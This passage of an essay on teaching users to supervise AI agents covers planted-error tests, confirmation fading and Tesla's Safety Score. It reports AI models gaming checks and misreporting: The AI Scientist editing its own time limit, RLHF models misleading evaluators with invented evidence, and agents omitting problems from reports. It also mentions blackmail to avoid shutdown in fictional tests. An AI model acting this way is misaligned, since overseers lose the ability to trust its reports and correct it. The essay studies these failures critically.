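False alarms, where a user refuses a correct action, are much easier to measure, because nearly every prompt without a planted error is for a correct action. Of 650 prompts, 637 would have no planted error, enough to tell a user who wrongly refuses 2% from one who wrongly refuses 10%. The software would have to check the false alarm rate too, or a user could pass by refusing everything.

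An agent could test users faster by showing them 40 commands, 13 of them wrong, in a single 15-minute practice session. But this would measure whether users can catch errors when they are looking for them. Planting errors in ordinary work measures whether users catch them late in a session, when Anthropic's testers did worst.

Actions blocked by an automatic check are another source of real errors. In the earlier illustration, about one in six of these actions was dangerous, so the user would see 13 real errors within about 80 prompts. But the user would already know that the check had flagged the action, which makes the task easier. Someone would also have to determine which of the blocked actions were really dangerous.

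With numbers like these, software can't certify most users with much confidence. It could more realistically use a few planted errors to find the users who miss nearly everything. Someone who catches 14% of errors has a 64% chance of missing three in a row, compared with 0.1% for someone who catches 90%, so three misses are a good reason to offer more help.

### What skill is a reason to stop asking about

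Confirmations are most useful when the user is skilled, because they prevent harm only if the user catches the mistake. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 would destroy four hours of work. Asking a user who catches 5% of such errors saves an average of 0.7 seconds of work per action, while asking one who catches 90% saves 13 seconds. If a prompt takes five seconds to answer, the agent should keep asking the skilled user and stop asking the less skilled one.

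There are still good reasons for confirmations to fade. Explanations and practice questions should fade as the user learns from them and no longer needs them. Prompts about reversible actions can fade too, because a skilled user is more likely to notice a mistake afterwards and can then reverse it. Skilled users can also judge for themselves which actions they want to see. But the user's skill is no reason to stop prompts about serious and irreversible harm, because noticing the damage later doesn't undo it.

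However skilled the user becomes, an agent should still ask for confirmation before actions such as paying money, sending messages to other people, publishing private material or deleting the only copy of something. It should also ask before loosening its own limits, since one careless approval could remove every later safeguard. And it should keep asking what the user wants when a request is unclear, because the user's skill doesn't help the agent know which files matter.

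If few actions qualify, these prompts will be rare, and people heed warnings better when they are rare and usually justified. A developer who puts too many actions on the list would recreate the approval fatigue that fading is meant to prevent.

Even when actions are harmless, an agent that asks nothing until the end can waste time. Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled where an agent should pause for confirmation in a multi-step task. In a first study with eight people, they saw users repeatedly confirm a result, diagnose what had gone wrong, correct it and have the agent redo the later steps. If step three of ten is wrong, the agent has to redo eight steps when the user checks only at the end, but three when the user checks after step five. The model places pauses where they minimise the expected time.

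Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. Pausing at the chosen points cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The model treats a mistake as time lost, so it doesn't apply to mistakes that nobody can repair. But it suggests that the last stage of fading, a list at the end of the task, removes too many confirmations for long tasks in which later steps build on earlier ones.

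### When to test again

A user's record applies to the agent they were supervising at the time. The student may have learned that one model rushes to reset the project when a repair fails. The next version may never do that, but may leave problems out of its reports, as GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did more often than the model before them. The student's knowledge of git would still be useful, but they would have to relearn where to look for problems.

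When an agent's scores change, Weber and Taneja want the software to work out whether the agent has got worse, the person's way of working has changed, or the standard for judging the agent has shifted, since each calls for a different response. After a demotion, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

Discarding users' past results after every update would be excessive. One compromise is to give old results less weight. If the software halves the weight of a user's thirteen catches when a new model arrives, the estimated probability that the user catches more than 80% of errors falls from 96% to 81%. Six more catches in a row bring it back to 95%. With one planted error in every 50 prompts, those six catches would still take 300 prompts, or three working weeks at 20 prompts a day, for each kind of action. Because developers release new models every few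 months, some users would spend much of their time being retested.

The weight of one half is arbitrary. A developer could choose a better one by comparing the old and new models' mistakes before release, and could base new planted errors on what had changed. Retesting also makes sense when the agent gains access to something new, such as a company's email, or when the user returns after several months away.

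### Tesla's Safety Score

In September 2021, Tesla let American owners who had bought its "Full Self-Driving" package request a test version for city streets, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Rolls Out "FSD Beta Button" & "Safety Score"* (2021). To get access, they first had to earn a high enough Safety Score, which the car calculated from their driving. Despite the package's name, the driver still had to watch the road and be ready to take over.

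Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* gives the original formula, which estimated the risk of a collision from five things: forward collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and whether Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance system, had shut off because the driver ignored three warnings to pay attention. Apart from those shut-offs, the formula did not count what drivers did while Autopilot was on. The score therefore mostly measured how well people drove, although access meant they would be supervising a machine.

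The formula gave little weight to the one factor that concerned supervision. On an otherwise perfect day, a forced shut-off lowered the score from 100 to about 95, while the worst possible result for hard braking lowered it to about 78. Tesla had fitted the weights to the risk of collisions over 9.6 billion kilometres of driving, which is different from a driver's ability to catch the software's mistakes.

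Drivers also learned to raise the score without driving more safely. According to Vice's *Tesla Drivers Say They Can Easily Cheat Tesla's Safety Score*, the published formula gave them a reason to avoid braking hard even when it was safer to brake hard, such as at a yellow light or for a cyclist. Some said they could erase a bad drive by restarting the car's console before it sent the data. One driver offset a hard stop by circling the neighbourhood and repeatedly braking very gently. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* shows that the company later stopped counting hard braking when the car detected a yellow light.

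Tesla gradually relaxed the requirement and then dropped it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that access would go to a few "expert and careful drivers". InsideEVs' *Any Tesla Driver Can Now Join Full Self-Driving Beta* reports that the company at first required a perfect score of 100 and then gradually lowered the minimum. *Tesla's Full Self Driving Software Now Open to All* (Hope, 2022) says that by the last stage drivers needed a score of 80 and 100 miles on Autopilot. In November 2022, Tesla dropped both conditions for anyone in North America who had bought the package, which by then cost $15,000.

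The software may have improved enough to justify this, but the score couldn't have shown that, because it didn't measure how well drivers supervised. The company also had many customers who had paid for a feature they couldn't use. An agent's developer would face similar pressure if paying users kept failing a test they had to pass to get fewer prompts.

Drivers once had to raise their Safety Score to use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla still calculates the score, but now uses it to give drivers feedback and potentially lower their insurance costs. According to Tesla's *Safety Score*, the current version also includes a combined score that counts every mile driven with the system on as a perfect 100. A driver who scores 70 by hand can therefore raise their combined score to 85 by using the system for half their miles.

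## Who should do the teaching

Tesla designed and calculated the Safety Score, and it sold the software that drivers needed a good score to use. A company whose agent teaches its own users would have a similar conflict of interest. It would also have more influence over those users than Tesla had over drivers, because the agent would give the lessons.

An agent that teaches its user to supervise it affects what the user looks for, what they count as an error and when they stop checking. If the student's agent teaches that deleting files is the main danger, the student will check deletions closely and may pay less attention to which data a figure shows. If the student refuses an edit and the agent says the refusal was unnecessary, the student will be more willing to accept such edits, whether or not the agent was right. And if the agent judges when the student has learned enough, it also decides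 when the prompts stop.

None of this requires bad intent. An agent can't warn people about a mistake it doesn't recognise. If the agent that used one fruit fly to represent the whole group had written a lesson on its method, it might well have presented the shortcut as sound. Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer lessons that leave users confident, since refusals slow the work and distrustful users may leave. A team that compares two lessons and keeps the one after which people finish more tasks could easily pick the worse lesson without wanting careless users.

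### The approval feedback loop

Training could strengthen this bias. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which a tired user approves a plan because its rationale reads fluently, and the developer counts the approval as a sign that the plan was good. Training on such approvals then favours the features that led to them, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give users less to question the next time.

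The loop can arise whenever a developer measures approval but wants correct, well-examined work. Mitchell and colleagues write that the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They base their argument on related research and haven't measured the loop in a deployed agent. Developers who also train on other evidence, such as whether code passes tests, would weaken the loop for errors the tests catch.

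For teaching, the loop has an awkward consequence, which is that a good lesson lowers the approval rate. The approval rate is 1 minus the correction rate. With *e* again as the share of plans that are wrong,

approval rate = 1 − [*eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*]

Suppose 10% of an agent's plans are flawed. The table compares a lesson that improves the user's judgement with one that only reassures the user.

| | Before any lesson | After a good lesson | After a reassuring lesson |
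|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans caught | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound plans wrongly rejected | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Approval rate | 96.2% | 92.2% | 99.0% |
| Flawed plans let through, per 100 plans | 8 | 4 | 9 |

The good lesson halves the number of flawed plans that get through, but a developer who judged lessons by approval would drop it and keep the reassuring one.

### Evidence that approval and judgement come apart

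The best-known experiment on this is now two years old and used small models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a *reward model* learns to imitate people's ratings and the developer then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The models answered questions about long stories or wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and didn't know whether it came from the model before or after this training.

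Training the models made people approve more of their outputs without making the outputs much more correct. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points in programming. In the first version of the story task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still partly wrong and harder to read.

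Later work casts doubt on how much of this came from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task were not given the story. They could reward an answer for sounding convincing but could not check it against the story. The software also cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran one version with full stories, a newer model and some smaller fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off roughly a third of the problems.

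The original experiment still suggests that hurried people accept more wrong answers when a model argues for them persuasively. But it is weak evidence that standard training produces such arguments. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between feedback from paid annotators, which the experiment was meant to represent, and feedback from a product's users. They accept that, in real products, training on users' feedback has already created an incentive to mislead people. Approvals of an agent's plans are feedback from users, so the critique offers little reassurance to a developer who trains on them.

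Research on conversations suggests the same. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophantic models endorsed users' behaviour more often than human judges of the same situations did, yet users preferred and trusted these models more. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study of real conversations with Claude. In some of these, people's beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality, and those people rated the conversations favourably.

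Neither study tested whether people became worse at supervising an agent. Still, sycophancy would be a serious fault in a teacher who has to tell users which of their approvals were mistakes. A sycophantic agent could tell the user that approving `git restore .` had been reasonable, and the user would probably enjoy that lesson more than an accurate one.

### Ways to limit the agent's influence

People could write a fixed curriculum for the agent to deliver. Outsiders could read it, and it could include mistakes that the agent doesn't recognise, such as the fruit fly shortcut. This would remove much of the agent's influence over what counts as an error, but the company would still employ the writers. The agent might also stop making the listed mistakes but keep making others if it faced pressure similar to that on Wen and colleagues' model, which learned to pass simple tests without learning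 to write correct programs. Mitchell and colleagues worry more generally that agents could learn which failures their users are likely to notice.

A separate teaching model could instead read the record of a session and give the lessons without doing any of the work. Its developer would not need to train it on approvals, so it could stay out of the feedback loop. However, a teacher built on the same model as the agent would probably share many of the agent's blind spots. The teacher would also need the raw record of commands, because if it read only the agent's summary, it would depend on what the agent included. A model from another company would be more independent, but the user would have to share their files with a second company.

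Outside auditors could check the lessons against the raw record, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for agents' summaries. They could also check whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users tire. The most useful audit would show taught and untaught users the same errors, chosen by the auditor, and compare how often each group catches them and how often it raises false alarms. That could expose a lesson that reassures people without helping them, though perhaps only after many people had taken it. Auditors also need access, which a large organisation can insist on before adopting an agent but the student can't.

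Where possible, the best way to handle the conflict of interest is to send users to evidence that the agent doesn't control, such as `git status`. A bank statement shows whether a payment went through, and an airline's website shows what the agent booked. But the agent could still direct the user to a check that happens to pass, and no outside record can show whether one fly can represent a group.

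The agent must also be unable to change the evidence. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An agent that can edit a project could likewise change a test or log that its user has learned to trust.

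In a sensible arrangement, people other than the agent would write the list of errors, and the lessons would point to outside evidence wherever it exists. Confirmations would become less frequent under a published rule that the agent can't change, and auditors would test whether users had become better at supervising the agent.

### Comparing the teachers

The agent's developer, the user's employer or an independent trainer could also teach, and each has different strengths.

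| Teacher | Knowledge of the agent | Timing | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Sees the task and the files, but not its own blind spots | At the moment of a decision | Little beyond the user's time | Lowest |
| The developer | Sees failures across many users | In the first session and after updates | Spread over all users | Low, since it gains when people use the agent more |
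| The employer | Knows the work and what a mistake would cost, but sees less of how the agent fails elsewhere | Before use and at intervals | Trainers and staff time | Moderate, since it pays for both mistakes and delays |
| An independent course | Relies on public information and its own tests | Usually long before a real decision | A fee or public money | Highest, unless developers fund it |

Employers are less neutral than they may seem. Mitchell and colleagues' rule that overseers shouldn't benefit from approval applies just as much to whoever decides how much checking is enough, so a manager with a deadline is a poor choice to make that decision. But an employer can give the decision to someone else, such as a security team, whereas an agent that grades its own supervisor is judging the oversight of its own work.

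At work, it makes sense to divide the teaching. The developer can disclose how the agent fails, the employer can decide which errors matter and when users may stop checking, and the agent can give a short lesson when a decision comes up.

Most people who use agents at home will have no teacher except the agent and its developer. This is a strong reason to let the agent teach, but it also makes the conflict of interest more dangerous, because nobody else is checking the lessons. Consumer groups, libraries or public agencies could write lessons on common tasks such as payments and bookings, and developers could let users choose those lessons instead of the company's. An independent body could also test developers' lessons and publish the results.

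### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act largely leaves this gap open for home users. It places duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on *deployers*, who use them under their own authority. The definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
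| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate or use AI on their behalf | Now |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

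The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, introduced the current wording of Article 4 and the later dates. Article 4 previously required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Organisations must now support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers explained that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden for smaller companies.

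The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed both, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The 2027 date applies to sensitive uses such as education and asylum, and the 2028 date to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

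The European Commission's copy of the current *Article 14* lists what an overseer must be able to do, which includes understanding the system's limits, detecting anomalies, overriding its output, stopping it safely and remaining aware of automation bias. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A teaching agent could therefore help a provider comply, but so could other measures. Awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself, as with the spacecraft students who had only heard a warning.

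Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out a mismatch in how the Act divides these duties. Providers must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace and depends on people's motivation and how the organisation runs, as well as on the system's design. They add that the duty would be hard to enforce, because showing that someone relied too much on a system often requires knowing the right answer, which nobody knows for many decisions. They propose that technical standards refer to the latest research on the bias.

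The European Commission's *Article 26* partly makes up for the mismatch by requiring deployers to provide trained overseers. But it also requires deployers to use a system in line with the provider's instructions, so a provider can still influence what an employer teaches its staff to look for.

These duties will affect few people who use agents. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An agent that helps decide asylum claims could be among them, but one that repairs a student's plotting script almost certainly isn't. Article 4 doesn't cover the student either, because someone working on a personal project isn't on the developer's staff or using the agent on the developer's behalf.

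### Whether users may decline to be taught

Users should be able to decline lessons when only their own files and time are at stake, even if they would benefit from them. They may be working on a disposable copy, or may know more than the agent assumes. Requiring lessons also takes stronger evidence than offering them does, and the evidence that lessons work is mixed.

The agent can state the risk before it accepts a refusal, so that beginners know what they are turning down. For example, it can tell the student that it sometimes runs commands that overwrite unrecorded work. It could offer the lesson again after a close call, though users would start dismissing the offers if they came too often. Declining a lesson also shouldn't switch off backups, automatic checks or confirmations for irreversible actions.

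The answer changes when other people, such as a company's customers, would be harmed without having had a say. Societies make drivers pass a test for much the same reason. The comparison supports a compulsory test of oversight only if the test measures the right skill, which Tesla's Safety Score didn't. Such a test would also fail many capable people, as the earlier calculation for planted errors showed.

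Restricting what the agent can do would be fairer than forcing its user to learn. Someone who declines the lessons could still have the agent draft emails, but a qualified colleague would have to approve them before they were sent. The same rule could apply to users who took the lessons but failed the test. Users would keep their right to decline without passing the risk on to others, though some would have to wait for a colleague's approval.

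Developers might also use a declined lesson to avoid blame. If the student skips a lesson on git and the agent then destroys a morning's work, the developer could argue that the student accepted the risk. But skipping the lesson doesn't mean the student agreed to let the agent run a destructive command without checking for uncommitted changes. If skipping lessons excused developers, they would have less reason to make agents safe for people who skip them.

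## How teaching behaviour could be trained and tested

Developers who want an agent to teach can write rules into the product, train the model on written principles, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of what it does. Rules are the easiest to write and check, while reinforcement learning is the hardest to get right but the only method that can base rewards on whether users get better at catching mistakes.

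### Rules in the product

Much of the proposal needs no judgement from the model. Ordinary software can attach git's list of changed files to every command that discards edits, record which planted errors the user catches, and apply a published rule for asking the user less often. This software works the same way whatever the model writes, and outsiders can read its code.

The model has to do the rest, such as working out what a particular user doesn't know. A developer can ask for this in a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. OpenAI's extra instructions for Codex led the agent to mention obstacles more often, so instructions can change how an agent reports on its work.

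But a model may follow such instructions too rigidly. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) told a small model to ask follow-up and clarifying questions. The model did slightly better at writing, coding and mathematics with simulated users, but it sometimes asked questions when nothing was unclear. One person who tried it complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". Today's models are far more capable, but an agent whose only instruction is to teach beginners could still explain `git restore .` to someone who learned it last month.

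### Principles used in training

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants. Anthropic previously used something closer to a simple list of principles, according to *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026). The new document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight.

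An agent can obey that principle without making anyone better at oversight. The student's agent, for example, asked for permission to run `git restore .` and would have accepted a refusal. Teaching would need its own principle, perhaps that an agent should leave its users better able to judge its next proposal. It would also need an explanation of when this matters more than finishing quickly.

A principle is only useful if the model applies it in situations its training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* with fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a very similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about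 3%.

They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These conversations look much less like the test, but they worked as well as the largest set of close imitations and used one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on close imitations had improved the test results but not the audit results.

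Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues also found that this training didn't carry over well to situations where the model could act as an agent. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed to use the tools.

If teaching works the same way, a developer shouldn't rely on thousands of sessions in which an agent explains git commands. It might do better to add conversations in which someone asks how to check a builder's work or supervise a new colleague, with answers that explain why one check is more informative than another. The developer could then test whether the agent points users to independent evidence in an area the training didn't cover, such as travel bookings.

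There is reason to doubt that it would. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results from Kutasov and colleagues are compatible with this, because some of their methods also failed to carry over, and they tested the better ones mostly on smaller models and a few kinds of misconduct. An agent might teach well in short coding sessions but stop teaching after two hundred actions in a long one.

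Even if the principle carried over perfectly, it would only produce an agent that tries to teach. Developers can easily check session records for attempts to teach, but they can't tell from the records whether the user learned anything. This makes teaching harder to improve than many other behaviours. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could score each attempt on public benchmarks within minutes or hours, whereas a benchmark for teaching would need human participants.

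### A reward for what users learn

A developer could define the reward as

*R* = *H* − *aF* − *bT*

where *H* is the user's later catch rate without help, *F* is their later false alarm rate, and *T* is the number of hours the lessons took. "Without help" means that the agent gives no explanations or warnings during the test.

The weights *a* and *b* depend on how harmful mistakes are. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 would destroy four hours of work, and that wrongly refusing a good action wastes a minute. Over 1,000 actions, a user who caught every error would save four hours, while one who refused every good action would waste almost 17 hours. If a reward of 1 represents four hours, then *a* is about 4.2 and *b* is 0.25.

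If a half-hour lesson raises the catch rate from 14% to 40% and the false alarm rate stays the same, the reward rises by 0.26 − 0.125, or about 0.14. If the lesson also raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 10%, the reward instead falls by about 0.20, because the user wastes more time refusing good actions than they save by catching bad ones. Catches would count for much more for a user whose agent can delete a company's database.

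This reward arrives late. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) updated their models up to 200 times in a training run. If each update had to wait four weeks for users' results, a run of 200 updates would take about 15 years. A developer could give thousands of users randomly chosen lessons, wait once, and train on all the results. But by then the agent might be making different mistakes, and users would also have learned from colleagues or from losing work.

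The reward is also noisy, because each user sees only one planted error and either catches it or misses it. Suppose users have a 25% chance of catching the error after a good lesson, and a 13.6% chance, the same as Anthropic's testers, after a useless one. If we compare one user from each group, they get the same result 68% of the time, and the user with the useless lesson does better 10% of the time. Telling the two lessons apart in training would require many users per lesson.

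Developers therefore often train with *simulated users*, AI models playing the part of a person. A simulated user can finish a month of sessions in an afternoon and take the test immediately. The developer can also repeat the same session with a different lesson, which is impossible with a person who has already learned from the first lesson.

However, a model playing a beginner can already explain what `git restore .` does, so it may appear to learn this from a terrible explanation, or appear not to learn it from a good one. It also has no deadline and may read everything, whereas staff in the hospital phishing trial quickly closed most of their lessons. An agent trained on such users could learn to give long, thorough lessons that real people close. Developers can make simulated users skip lessons, forget things and miss commands as often as real people do, but they would still need to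 check the result with real people.

### What developers have trained so far

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trained a coding assistant to leave important choices to the programmer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find out what a user wants by asking easy questions. Neither project tested whether people later became better at catching an agent's mistakes, nor did *CollabLLM* or *The Oversight Game*.

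| Project | What the training favours | Users during training | Study with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CollabLLM* | A good final result, little to read, an engaging conversation | Simulated | 201 people writing documents |
| Empowerment | Suggestions that stop where the programmer has a real choice | None (the assistant learns from finished programs) | 18 people writing code |
| Scalable Interactive Oversight | Fewer "don't care" replies, and in one version a better final document | Simulated | One person on ten tasks, before this training |
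| *The Oversight Game* | Fewer unsafe actions, with as few questions and reviews as possible | A second model in the human's role | None |

*CollabLLM* comes closest to the kind of reward needed to train teaching, because it judges a reply by simulating several ways the conversation could continue and scoring how each turns out. A clarifying question can therefore score higher than an immediate answer. In the human study, participants were 17.6% more satisfied than with the original model and spent 10.4% less time.

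The trained model also asked more questions in a type of task it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. It got better at telling the two apart (*d′*, the signal-detection measure of this ability, rose from about 0.3 to 0.7), but much of the change was a greater readiness to ask. More importantly for teaching, Wu and colleagues looked no more than three turns ahead. A reward for teaching would have to extend to another session, weeks later, in which the user gets no help.

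Ellis and colleagues use *empowerment* to mean how much a person's next action affects what happens later, measured by the mutual information between the two. When programmers write routine code, their next words are easy to predict and so have little influence. The assistant therefore learns to finish predictable code and stop at the next real decision. It trains on the longest continuation whose probability, as estimated by a language model, is above a threshold, which was about 80% in the simulations.

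In the study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than one that made longer suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But users can have influence without understanding it. The student at the `git restore .` prompt doesn't know that one click decides whether the morning's work survives. An assistant trained this way would have no particular reason to explain that.

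Zhou, Xi and colleagues split the design of a website into small decisions. The user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know", and the model uses the answers to decide what to ask next. With simulated users, the documents describing the website met up to 54% more of the users' requirements than documents produced through an ordinary conversation. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 54% came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worse with an ordinary conversation than with no conversation at all. Compared with no conversation, the improvement was 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and under 4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

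Training the questioner to get fewer "don't care" replies improved the documents slightly, from 52.7% of requirements met to 53.6%. Adding an expert's score raised this to 55.9%. With the users' replies alone, the gains came from the two parts of the document the questioner had trained on, and two of the other three parts got worse. The reward could also discourage useful questions. If the agent asks whether to keep unrecorded edits, the student might say "don't care" because they haven't yet learned what those are.

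*The Oversight Game* models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and a human who chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, whenever acting alone is better for the agent than asking, it is no worse for the human. In the version they trained, both players share one reward, so this result follows almost by definition. In tests on 30 simulated tasks involving tools such as email and smart locks, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

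The game leaves out the problem that teaching is meant to solve. In the tool tasks, the next step was always safe if the agent asked and the "human" chose to oversee, whereas a person who catches 14% of errors would offer much less protection. The lay summary of *The Oversight Game* also warns that people stop giving useful responses if an agent asks too often, but in the game each question carries the same fixed penalty and never makes the human less responsive. A version with teaching would let the human's skill grow with feedback and fall with fatigue. The agent might then learn to ask a few instructive questions early on, even if they took more time that day than they saved.

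### Measures that would mislead

Because the real reward is slow to arrive, developers will be tempted to use a quicker one. Approvals are the easiest to collect, but a good lesson can lower the approval rate, as the feedback loop showed. Ellis and colleagues saw a similar problem in their simulations. Suggestions capped at ten tokens (word fragments) were accepted about as often as the trained assistant's, but led to fewer correct programs.

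User satisfaction is a better guide when users can see the quality of the result. People don't always reward flattery. One participant in the *CollabLLM* study complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But the participants were judging documents they could read. The student who approves `git restore .` may be very satisfied with the agent until they open the other two scripts and find their edits gone.

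*Quiz scores* measure what users know when asked. The students in the app store experiment passed their quiz but still installed forbidden apps. An agent could also raise scores by teaching users the answers, much as Claude improved on a test after training on close imitations of it.

*The number of interventions*, like the correction rate, depends on the agent as well as the user. Suppose a user stops 60% of wrong actions and 2% of good ones. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the share of all actions the user stops falls from 7.8% to 3.2%, even though the user's skill hasn't changed. Rewarding an agent for fewer interventions could train it to hide its problems, and rewarding it for more could train it to make obvious mistakes.

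If the agent chose the test errors, it could also inflate the rate at which users later catch them, either by planting easy ones or by teaching users to recognise the ones it planted. People outside the training team should therefore write the errors and keep them out of the agent's training data.

### A decisive trial

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) suggested studying oversight with tasks that specialists can do but that neither ordinary people nor the model can do alone. People who chatted with an unreliable model did much better than the model alone, and better than they did unaided. This measured how well people perform with help. To learn whether an agent teaches, researchers also have to test how well people perform after the help is removed.

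Researchers could recruit new users who agree to see harmless planted errors at unannounced times, and randomly assign some of them a teaching agent for four weeks. The other users would join one of three comparison groups.

| Comparison group | What its members get | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | The same model, which asks for permission but gives no lessons | Whether the lessons help |
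| Lessons from elsewhere | The plain agent, with the same lessons on a separate website | Whether it matters that the agent is the teacher |
| Automatic check alone | The same model with a check that allows or blocks each action | Whether teaching prevents more harm than a check |

Four weeks after the lessons end, everyone except the group with the automatic check would switch to the plain agent. During ordinary work, one permission prompt would show a wrong command in place of the real one, as in Anthropic's experiment. Users would also see ten correct commands that look alarming, such as one that deletes old build files, to measure false alarms. The researchers would record the time users spent on lessons, prompts and repairs.

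In the automatic-check group, the software would check the same commands. The researchers should also run the check on every command the other groups see, to find out whether taught users catch errors it misses.

Some planted errors should be of kinds the lessons covered, and others of new kinds. A second test after three months would measure how much users retain. A third, with another company's agent, would measure whether they can supervise a system that fails in different ways. The results should include everyone assigned to a group, even those who turned the lessons off, because counting only people who finished would select the most careful users.

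The number of people depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the catch rates in two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If *p*₁ is 13.6%, as it was for Anthropic's testers, and *p*₂ is 25%, the formula gives 184 people per group. A slightly more exact formula gives 187, so about 190 per group would be enough.

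| Difference in catch rate | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% to 40% | A very effective lesson | 40 |
| 13.6% to 25% | A useful lesson | 190 |
| 13.6% to 20% | A modest lesson | 530 |
| 20% to 25% | The agent teaches slightly better than a website | 1,090 |
| 13.6% to 14.8% | A lesson as weak as the hospital's phishing training | 13,000 |

If 30% of people dropped out before the test, four groups of 190 would require about 1,090 recruits, roughly as many as Anthropic hired for its experiment. A large developer could afford that, but a study of that size would only show whether a useful lesson works. Testing whether the agent teaches slightly better than a website would take almost six times as many people.

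The trial would need fewer people if each person were shown several errors. With five errors each, and a moderate correlation of 0.3 between the same person's results, it would need about 80 people per group for the useful lesson and 480 for the comparison with a website. But anyone who noticed the first error might look harder for the other four, so the researchers should analyse the results for the first error separately.
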